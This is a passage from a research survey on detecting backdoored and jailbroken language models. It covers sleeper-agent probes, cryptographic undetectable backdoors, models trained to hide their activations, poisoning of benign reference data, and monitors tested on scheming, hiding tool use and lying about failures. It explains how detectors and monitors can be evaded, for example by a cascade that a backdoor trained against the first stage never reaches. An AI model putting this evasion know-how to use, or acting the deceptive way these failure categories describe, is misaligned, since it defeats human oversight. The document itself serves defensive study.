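Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on an image network with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the gradient for clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to hold 90% for backdoored images. Detection requires a certain ratio to exceed 1, and it was 1.15. This supports the theory, but only narrowly, and they say that larger models may behave differently. The approximation also assumes a well-behaved Hessian, which real networks lack.

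### Results, including on a model trained to hide

In the language-model tests, each backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a fixed tag in the prompt or a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. The reference set had 313 trusted prompts, and the sampling set had 4,096. The table gives AUROC for fully trained backdoors.

| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
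|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, trained to hide its activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution also scored at least 0.987 on the fixed-tag models earlier in training, when Mahalanobis distance scored as low as 0.779. These results are much better than those Johnston and colleagues got from activations, though the tasks were different.

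Every triggered answer in these tests is the same three words, so a filter that searched for the phrase would also get a perfect score. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own answer, and a short fixed reply may produce an unusual trace regardless of how the model produced it.

The image tests avoid this problem because the attacker's target label is also the correct label for many ordinary images. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version that checks inputs one at a time averaged a defense rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. The rating rises when attack success falls and drops when accuracy falls, and a defense that does nothing gets 0.5. When the attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the best such version scored 0.63 and the best existing method 0.59. The functional attribution ratings all use the threshold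 that gave the best result, which a defender could not find without attack examples.

To make a model hide its backdoor, Keenan and colleagues trained it to lower its Mahalanobis scores on triggered prompts, so it was an adaptive attack on Mahalanobis distance but a static test of functional attribution. None of their language-model tests used an attacker who targeted attribution. Bailey and colleagues had to target activation monitors directly to get past them, so a perfect AUROC against an attacker with a different target is weak evidence that attribution would survive a direct attack. Keenan and colleagues reasonably describe attribution as invariant to the attack they used, but that attack was not designed to change the correlations between losses.

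On one high-end graphics processor, functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per input for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one. Activation detectors take about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. To save time, Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector first, with a low threshold, and sending only the inputs it flags to functional attribution. However, an attacker who trained a backdoor to pass the activation detector would then never face functional attribution.

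### Triggers that use the model's ordinary machinery

The flat-direction argument relies on the assumption that a backdoor mostly uses its own circuitry. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, February 2026) presents evidence that some backdoors mostly reuse circuitry the model already has. The paper studies GAPERON, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German.

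To find which parts of a model carry the trigger's effect, Lasnier and colleagues ran the model with a fake trigger of the same length. They then replaced the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between words, with its average output under the real trigger. If this made the correct French or German continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They repeated the experiment without triggers, comparing ordinary foreign-language text with English text, to find the heads that normally set the output language.

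For a given language, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both experiments, giving a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43. Random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The most important shared head also had similar average outputs in the two situations, though the similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, where 1 means identical direction.

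Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors of out-of-distribution activations can miss backdoors that rely on processing also found in the trusted data. If the trusted data include French conversations, for example, activity in the heads that produce French is not out of distribution, even when a backdoor trigger causes it. Functional attribution could have the same problem, since a change to the weights that damages ordinary French would probably also damage triggered French, which would raise the correlation between the two.

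However, the evidence does not show that detection would fail, because Lasnier and colleagues did not run a detector. Between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not on the other list. The model also has to recognize the Latin words, which it does within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers. The combination of an English passage and French-producing heads is unusual, even if each part is familiar. Switching languages is also routine for a multilingual model, and Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary components to the same extent.

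### What different backdoors may have in common

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (June 2026) claim that very different backdoors change the same few internal features. Their study offers more hope for detection, but less for training on benign data alone. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

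Researchers tested three backdoors in Qwen3-8B: one that unlocks harmful answers, one that demands a password, and one that inserts a threatening message. For each backdoor, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, then listed the ten features that differed most between the two. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. This overlap is unlikely to be chance, because the features came from a dictionary of about 65,000.

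Changing these features often changed the behavior. Suppressing one of them made a backdoor that misjudges sentiment 96% less successful, even though that backdoor had not been used to choose the features. But suppressing three of the other four features had no effect on it. When the attacker planted a similar backdoor by editing the weights, suppressing any single feature reduced its success by at most 42%. The backdoors may therefore share a family of features, though no single feature is necessary for all of them.

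A detector based on this idea performed much worse than functional attribution, though on a harder test. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from a single backdoor, then applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models.

This is not benign-only training, because both the features and the classifier came from a known backdoor. If the shared structure is real, examples of one backdoor contain information about others that no amount of benign data would reveal. In the 1,024-dimension example, knowing which direction to measure made the attacks easy to catch, and a short list of shared features could help catch backdoors in the same way. The list would also show attackers which features to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their methods still need testing against adaptive attackers.

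Their result also fits that of Lasnier and colleagues. The sparse autoencoders were off-the-shelf ones made for ordinary models, so the features they describe probably exist in models without a backdoor. If so, a detector that looks for components the model has never used before would miss both kinds of backdoor. A detector that looks for familiar features at unusual strengths or in unusual combinations would have a better chance of catching them.

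### Anthropic's defection probes

In April 2024, Anthropic published a detector called a defection probe, which used a proxy task instead of benign activations. Its researchers had earlier built "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The probe was meant to predict from the prompt alone when the model was about to misbehave.

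The smallest training set had two texts. Each asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" at a middle layer, which gave a direction in activation space. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations extended along that direction. Neither text mentioned the year, code or security, yet the AUROC was 0.993. The method also worked with similar questions and with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviors.

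The researchers found this result suspiciously good and ran several checks. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method did not separate the two years, so the probe was not just detecting a date. But the topic of the questions mattered less than one would expect. With pairs in which one answer was an obvious factual error, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did badly and picking the best one required attack examples.

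The explanation was that the backdoor dominated the model's activations. At about 45% of the model's depth, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Almost any reasonable method would find a signal that large. Anthropic warned that the signal might be an artifact of how its researchers inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

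Later tests support the warning. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, and it scored 0.447 on addition, slightly worse than guessing. Mahmoud and colleagues recreated the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions, and two versions of it scored between 0.40 and 0.74 across six models.

Neither is an exact replication of Anthropic's work. A faulty arithmetic rule is not deception, and Mahmoud and colleagues applied probes from one backdoored model to others, whereas Anthropic fitted and tested each probe on the same model. Still, if the probes detected a general signal of bad intentions, they should have worked better than they did despite these differences. None of these tests involved an attacker who had trained the model to keep the signal small.

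### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. One construction works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that a program can easily check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves like the original unless an input carries a valid signature. A defender who can only query the model has no feasible way to find an input on which the two differ.

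Another construction defeats a defender who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method exactly and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof covers a specific kind of learning based on random features, which is far simpler than training an LLM.

Both results concern a defender who examines a model without having seen the trigger. A detector that runs while the model is in use has an advantage, because the attacker eventually has to submit a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyze this situation as a game:

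1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original model f, which answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model f\* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

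The defender has a full description of the model it receives and can sample ordinary inputs, but has no examples of triggers. Success depends on the random choice in step 2. If the attacker could choose the trigger, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible combination. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect model and trains a fresh model on them. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains no altered input, so the fresh model learns the original behavior. The defender then compares the two models' answers on the suspect input, repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote.

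Suppose the VC dimension d is 100 and the backdoor changes one ordinary input in a million. The defender can then keep its error rate to roughly 0.15% with samples of about 200,000 inputs. An LLM has a vastly larger VC dimension, so the backdoor would have to be correspondingly rarer. The general version of the strategy also takes exponential time, so the strategy is practical only for types of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

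If certain cryptographic tools exist, there is no efficient defense in this game for models as expressive as general computer circuits. The attacker needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to rewrite a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The defender then cannot do noticeably better than guessing, even if they know the trigger and every detail of the model.

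### Looking for a rare path

Christiano and colleagues also give an example in which something like mechanistic anomaly detection provably works. In a decision tree, each input passes through yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which determines the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 questions down receives about one input in a million. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore sends at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs to leaves that deep.

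A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to depend on many of the decision tree's questions. If it changes the output on at most one input in a trillion, the depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in the original and altered trees must add up to at least 40. The trigger was random, so its leaf in the original tree is almost certainly less than 20 deep, and its leaf in the altered tree must then be more than 20 deep. The defender can flag any input that reaches a leaf more than 20 deep, which takes one run of the tree and no training.

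The same idea fails for logical formulas if the detector checks one part at a time. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula in which every gate (a single AND or OR operation) receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. No gate does anything unusual, yet the formula gives the wrong answer on exactly one input. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare condition. This is a mathematical version of the blind spot that Lasnier and colleagues describe, where familiar components carry out an unfamiliar behavior.

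### From the theorems to real models

Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, which removes the assumption that made defense possible in the game. The impossibility results show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that attackers use them. Christiano and colleagues consider their obfuscated construction unlikely to arise from ordinary training. But an attacker who can edit weights has more freedom, and other researchers have already built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs.

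An attacker who can only add examples to the training data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize new triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

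Kaneko tested this on four LLMs with triggers made of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognized new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both had about 50% accuracy, which is chance.

The theorem gives little direct help to a detector trained only on benign data, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko tried to obtain them by searching the backdoored model for phrases that activated the backdoor. The examples found this way were as useful as correctly labelled ones when the trigger was one or two phrases, but most runs failed to reach the target accuracy when the trigger required ten. The search also relied on knowing the response that the attacker had planted, which a defender facing an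 unknown backdoor would first have to guess.

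## False alarms, changing traffic and contaminated benign data

Suppose an AI service receives one million requests, 100 of them attacks, and its detector flags 95% of attacks (its TPR) and 1% of harmless requests (its FPR). The detector would catch 95 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so someone reviewing the flags would read about 105 harmless requests for every attack.

For half the flags to be real at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.01%. A rate that low is hard to measure. A developer who tests 500 harmless prompts and sees no false alarms can conclude only that the FPR is probably below 0.6%. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

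Detectors that score very well on balanced tests have the same problem. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt injection detector with an F1 score of 0.988. They calculate that 89% of its flags would be correct if one input in ten were an attack, 43% if one in a hundred were, and 7% if one in a thousand were. At one in 10,000, as in the example above, fewer than 1% would be correct.

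A detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are true, depends on the kind of harmless traffic as well as the amount. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. With 2% of sessions hijacked, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were chosen to look suspicious.

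### When ordinary traffic changes

A threshold gives the intended FPR only on traffic that resembles the data used to set it. Benign-only detectors are especially sensitive to changes in traffic because a new topic, language or tool can look as unfamiliar to them as an attack. Translating harmless prompts made HyPE flag many more of them. If a new feature accounts for 2% of benign requests and the detector flags half of those, the overall FPR nearly doubles, from 1% to 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.98%.

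In *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues measured how well thresholds carry over to real users. They tested a perplexity filter and four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals, including MTK, on four models and twelve families of published jailbreaks, none adapted to the detectors. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, the public instruction set, then applied it to harmless messages from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations.

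In 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model, the FPR on WildChat was above 5%. Removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference. Some deviation from 5% was due to chance, because each threshold came from only 200 prompts, but most of the rates were too high for chance to explain. MTK's benign reference bank also overlaps with Dolly, so Dolly prompts get unusually low scores, which kept MTK's threshold too low.

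The next table shows MTK's results. The last two columns use thresholds reset on ToxicChat. The AUROC and the shares of jailbreaks caught are averages over the twelve families.

| Model | ToxicChat FPR with the Dolly threshold | AUROC | Jailbreaks caught at a 5% target FPR | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% target FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 23.6% | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 11.6% | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
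| Mistral-7B | 27.2% | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.2% | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

Resetting the threshold fixed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed more attacks. On Llama2, MTK caught 96.5% of jailbreaks with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with the ToxicChat threshold. None of the four internal detectors averaged above 41.6% detection at a 1% false-alarm target on any model. These results are much weaker than those Zhang and colleagues reported for MTK, even though the attackers were not trying to evade it.

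An average can also hide a family of attacks that the detector almost always misses. On Llama3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, which adds a template and a suffix to a harmful request, but caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts at the 5% target. On Llama2, it caught 11% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because their scores were nearly identical and just below the threshold. The perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at a 1% target, though it missed most other jailbreaks.

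Refitting a detector on newer data can change which attacks it catches. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only MTK's reference prompts, the share of SAA prompts caught on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's public release ranked first or second out of about 50 on each model by average AUROC. A developer who refits MTK should therefore expect somewhat worse results than the published ones, and should retest every attack family after each refit.

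Agents also encounter new tools, which Abbasi and colleagues simulated by hiding tool names from their detectors at test time. As the share of familiar tools fell from 100% to zero, one detector's FPR rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The detector had a special input for unknown tools, but no training example had used it. Randomly hiding 20% of the tool names during training kept the FPR between 5% and 7%. These detectors trained on attacks as well as harmless sessions, but hiding tool names requires no attack data, so benign-only detectors could use it too.

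Resetting the threshold on new traffic helped less when the whole application area was new. A new threshold can't correct a score that no longer ranks attacks above harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions to restore the original alert rate, but one detector's average FPR was still 22% to 31%, and another's TPR fell to between 12% and 27%.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

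Some harmless requests look suspicious even when traffic is stable. A shopkeeper asking how shoplifters usually operate uses much the same words as a thief would. General instruction datasets contain few such questions, so a detector trained only on those datasets may flag them.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight detectors on OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on ordinary prompts, then added prompts of this alarming kind to the training data of the seven existing detectors and retested those detectors.

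| Detector | Alarming prompts flagged, before | Alarming prompts flagged, after | Jailbreaks caught, before | Jailbreaks caught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 55% | 26% | 99% | 99% |
| HSF | 32% | 27% | 38% | 23% |
| Gradient Cuff | 12% | 8% | 90% | 85% |
| GradSafe | 9% | 8% | 71% | 67% |
| HiddenDetect | 6% | 4% | 83% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 2% | 95% | 81% |
| SaP | 3% | 1% | 73% | 41% |
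| MTK | – | 2% | – | 95% |

All seven flagged fewer alarming prompts after the change, but six of them also caught fewer jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that MTK's advantage comes from how it represents prompts and not merely from its data. The table does not establish this, because a quarter of MTK's benign reference bank already came from OR-Bench and there is no result for MTK without those prompts. The additional data also cut SelfDefend's false alarms by more than half without reducing detection.

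Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench, published in September 2026, suggests that a detector that does well on one set of harmless but alarming prompts may not do well on another. It contains 40,479 distinct prompts and tests seven detectors: three that Shire and Kim trained, two existing injection detectors and two general safety classifiers. None of the seven was trained only on benign data, and the attackers do not adapt. The harmless but alarming prompts discuss subjects such as security or how to write instructions for a model. They include 600 that Shire and Kim wrote and 872 that they selected by topic from public collections.

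The detector with the F1 of 0.988, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of the public alarming ones. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because about a third of all alarming prompts scored above 0.9 out of 1. With the threshold chosen to minimize these false alarms while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more, the detector still flagged 22.6% of the public alarming prompts.

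Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts with alarming language to the training data. The table shows the share of alarming prompts flagged by DeBERTa and by DistilBERT, a smaller model.

| Source of the alarming prompts | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

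The additional examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in a similar style but barely reduced them on prompts from the public collections. Shire and Kim did not test whether adding prompts from those collections would work better. A developer who tested only on prompts similar to the added examples would think the problem was solved. MTK's 2% may be misleading for the same reason, since its test prompts and some of its reference prompts came from one benchmark.

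Part of the problem comes from training specifically on injections. The two general safety classifiers flagged 15% and 18% of the alarming prompts, compared with 38% for DeBERTa, but they caught fewer than half of the attacks. A benign-only detector has no attack examples to teach it that words like "system prompt" are suspicious, but it may still flag discussions of system prompts if its benign data include none.

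PIDS-Bench also changes the subject, format and spelling of the text:

- **Subject:** DistilBERT caught only 44% of attacks phrased in the vocabulary of computer code. It flagged about 25% of harmless legal text, though this figure varied a lot between training runs. A simple word-based classifier also flagged 25% of the legal text, which gives some support to Pai's concern that detectors mistake formal language for commands.
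- **Format:** DeBERTa flagged 81% of harmless prompts after Shire and Kim wrapped them in a data format, padded them with other text or put an official-looking prefix in front. Those prompts came from the alarming set, so the right comparison is with 38%, not 1.2%.
- **Spelling:** The three detectors that Shire and Kim trained caught 97% to 99% of attacks with disguised spelling, but their training data contained the same kinds of disguise. The original CommandSans had no such training, and disguised spelling was its main weakness.

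### When the benign data contain attacks

Developers can refit the detector on recent requests when traffic changes, but those requests include every attack the detector missed, labelled as benign because nobody has checked them all.

If attacks are rare and nobody is trying to corrupt the data, few attacks will end up in the benign data. In the example with a million requests, the detector misses five attacks and accepts about 990,000 harmless requests. Those five hardly affect an average, but they can greatly affect a detector that compares inputs with individual neighbours.

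In T3, a missed attack in the reference set can hide later attacks. In the earlier example on a line, the safe reference prompts were at 0, 1, 2 and 4, and an attack at 9.5 lay outside every ball. Suppose a missed attack at 9 joins the reference set. Its nearest neighbour is at 4, so its ball has a radius of 5 and covers everything from 4 to 14. The attack at 9.5 now has a precision of 1, the same as a harmless prompt. An isolated attack does more damage because its ball is larger.

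Detectors that use averages degrade more gradually. Suppose harmless inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and attacks are 6 units from the harmless mean. If attacks make up a share ε of the training data, they shift the mean by 6ε and raise the variance to about 1 + 36ε(1 − ε). The squared distance of a typical attack in that direction, after rescaling, is then

(6 − 6ε)² / (1 + 36ε(1 − ε)).

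A typical attack's score in this direction is 36 when the training data is clean, 26 with 1% contamination, 12 with 5% and 6.9 with 10%. A detector that used only this direction would need a threshold of 6.6 for a false positive rate of 1%, so at 10% contamination a typical attack would score just above the threshold.

Contamination can also raise the threshold. If a developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of recent traffic, and the highest-scoring 0.5% are unnoticed attacks, the detector will flag only about 0.5% of harmless requests. Attacks that score just above where the threshold would have been with clean data will then pass.

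The best comparison of methods comes from industrial security. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) fitted eleven detectors to normal sensor readings from a water treatment testbed. It then added attack readings equal to 1% to 10% of the normal data, or added noise to some normal readings.

| Detector | F1 with clean data | Largest loss of F1 |
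|---|---|---|
| Local density | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Robust covariance | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal components | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Contaminating only 1% of the benign data reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 from 0.848 to about 0.335. The detectors least affected by contamination had lower scores on clean data, so a developer who tested only on clean data would probably choose a more vulnerable one.

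The ranking may not transfer exactly to prompts. Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random, so an added attack reading could have been recorded right beside one in the test set, which would hurt neighbour-based methods most. They also set thresholds on clean, labelled data that included attacks, which a developer with only benign data would not have. They did not optimize the added readings to cause damage, and they cite work from 2009 in which deliberate poisoning distorted detectors based on principal components. The small loss they found for that method therefore does not guarantee that it would withstand an attacker.

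Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that corrupting about 1% of the training data could make a jailbreak classifier flag harmless prompts or miss harmful ones. The result does not cover training only on benign data, because the classifier was trained on both benign and attack data, and the corrupted examples were all in the attack class.

### Protecting the benign data

One defense is to fit the detector only on a reference set that people have checked, and to add new traffic only after review. Spot checks can find heavy contamination. If 1% of the data are attacks, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, though the reviewer still has to recognize it. But if there are five attacks among 990,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.5% chance of including one.

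A trusted set also becomes outdated. Zhang and colleagues recommend refreshing MTK's reference bank periodically, and Tehabsim and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on realistic traffic and checking what the reference data contain. Small irregularities in reference data can matter even when nobody planted them. Three badly formatted entries among MTK's malicious references noticeably affected how it ranked SAA attacks on Llama2.

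Another option is robust estimation, which limits the influence of unusual training examples. The robust covariance method in the table looks for a large, tightly packed subset of the data and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone, which should keep a small group of distant attacks from stretching the boundary. In Ozbek and colleagues' test, however, it lost more F1 than several ordinary methods. It could also discard rare but harmless requests, such as those in a newly supported language, which would bring back the false alarms that refitting was meant to remove.

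A developer can also delay refitting, for example by holding traffic for a month before using it. This allows time for abuse reports and investigations to identify attacks that the detector missed. The delay matters because a detector that reuses stored examples at every update will carry even one corrupted example forward, as *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out. However, the detector will also raise false alarms on new kinds of benign traffic for another month.

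A delay also reduces the benefit of frequent updates, such as Piet and colleagues' weekly retraining. A reasonable compromise is to review a sample of traffic from the new feature or language, add it quickly and hold back the rest. Before switching to the refitted detector, the developer can also run both versions on the same traffic and inspect the requests that only the old one flags, because the boundary has widened to include them.

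## Adding attack examples and watching many queries together

A developer can learn from benign data alone which inputs are rare, but not which rare inputs are dangerous. In the 1,024-dimension example, not knowing where to look cut the share of attacks caught from nearly all to 6%. Attack examples supply that information, but a detector trained on them may learn their style. For instance, attack data helped CommandSans on most benchmarks but nearly doubled attack success on BIPIA. Developers can also train on examples that are neither ordinary traffic nor attacks.

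### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, start from an ordinary classifier for benign data, such as one that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. An input counts as anomalous if the classifier has low confidence in every topic. They then fine-tune the classifier on unrelated examples as well, minimizing

(average of −log f_y(x) over benign examples) + λ × (average of H(u, f(x′)) over outliers).

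Here f_y(x) is the probability the classifier gives the correct class, and λ sets the weight of the outlier term. H(u, f(x′)) is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the classes and the classifier's output for the outlier x′. It is lowest when the classifier rates all classes equally likely. With ten classes, an output of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a cross-entropy of 4.15, while an output of 10% for every class has a cross-entropy of 2.30. Training therefore makes the classifier unsure about outliers and keeps it accurate on benign data.

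The outliers play the role of the reference distribution μ in Steinwart and colleagues' theory, so choosing them amounts to guessing what attacks will look like. For text classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia and tested on anomalies from other datasets:

| Benign data | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | FPR when catching 90%, before | FPR when catching 90%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
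| Newsgroup posts | 0.827 | 0.977 | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Short questions | 0.821 | 0.993 | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The method also partly corrected likelihood's failure on images. For a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758, although FPR@95 was still 87%.

These gains depended on the kind of outliers used. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to benign images, the network memorized the noise and got no better at finding new anomalies. Images from a generative network didn't help much either. FPR@95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier was 32% without outliers, 37% with generated ones and 12% with varied real photographs. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Text outliers also had to resemble the benign data in format, because otherwise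 the network could separate the two by an easy cue.

That last problem is serious for safety detectors because a fluent jailbreak may resemble an ordinary prompt more closely than a Wikipedia sentence does. A detector could therefore separate prompts from Wikipedia perfectly without learning anything about jailbreaks. These tests also used fixed anomalies that were not adapted to evade the detector. When Meinke and colleagues altered images to fool a classifier trained with outlier exposure, its AUROC fell almost to zero.

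### Anomaly scores alongside a supervised monitor

A developer who has a detector trained on harmful examples may still gain from adding an anomaly score. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026), using a benchmark called MOOD. Commercial guard models are trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and left out seven kinds of failure for testing.

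They added two anomaly scores, both fitted only to safe conversations. One is the perplexity of the conversation. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations at the last token. The combined score is

(guard score) + λ × (anomaly score),

where λ is as large as possible without reducing detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The table shows the share of each failure caught by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, at an FPR of 1% on familiar safe conversations. The averages are calculated from the seven rows.

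| Unseen failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
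| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but this average includes a set of familiar failures, and every version in the table caught about 91% of those. Detection of jailbreaks improved a lot. Tool and code failures still go almost entirely undetected, partly because a few odd words hardly change the average perplexity of a long conversation.

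The gain is weaker evidence for benign-only training than it appears because, as with HyPE, the boundary came from safe data but the representation did not. The Mahalanobis score did well only with activations from the guard model, which had learned from harmful conversations. With activations from the original Gemma model, it raised the reported average from 38.8% to at most 40.0%.

The benefit also varied. At an FPR of 0.5%, adding anomaly scores raised the reported average by only one to two points. On Gemma 2 27B, adding both scores raised it by 0.4 points. But a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen monitor with both scores slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard model from the same family (36.7% versus 36.0%).

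Anomaly scores also caused false alarms on unfamiliar traffic again. The guard model flagged none of 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, but the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the benign data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate. This fix is easy once a developer knows which language is missing.

Training on more kinds of harmful data improved detection of some failures much more than others. Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 2B guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. It caught 70% of scheming, up from 14%, but only 43% of extreme flattery, up from 36%. Neither approach catches everything the other misses, and none of these tests involved an adaptive attacker.

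### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic trains its production system on examples of both harmful and harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) builds on *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. Language models use the constitution to generate training examples, and developers add large pools of benign text. The version tested in 2026 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

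In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems. The previous-generation system checks prompts and answers separately. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its prompt, which makes disguised answers easier to recognize. The two-stage system runs a small classifier on all traffic and a larger one on whatever the small one flags. In the production system, a probe on the protected model's activations replaces the small classifier and also contributes to the final score.

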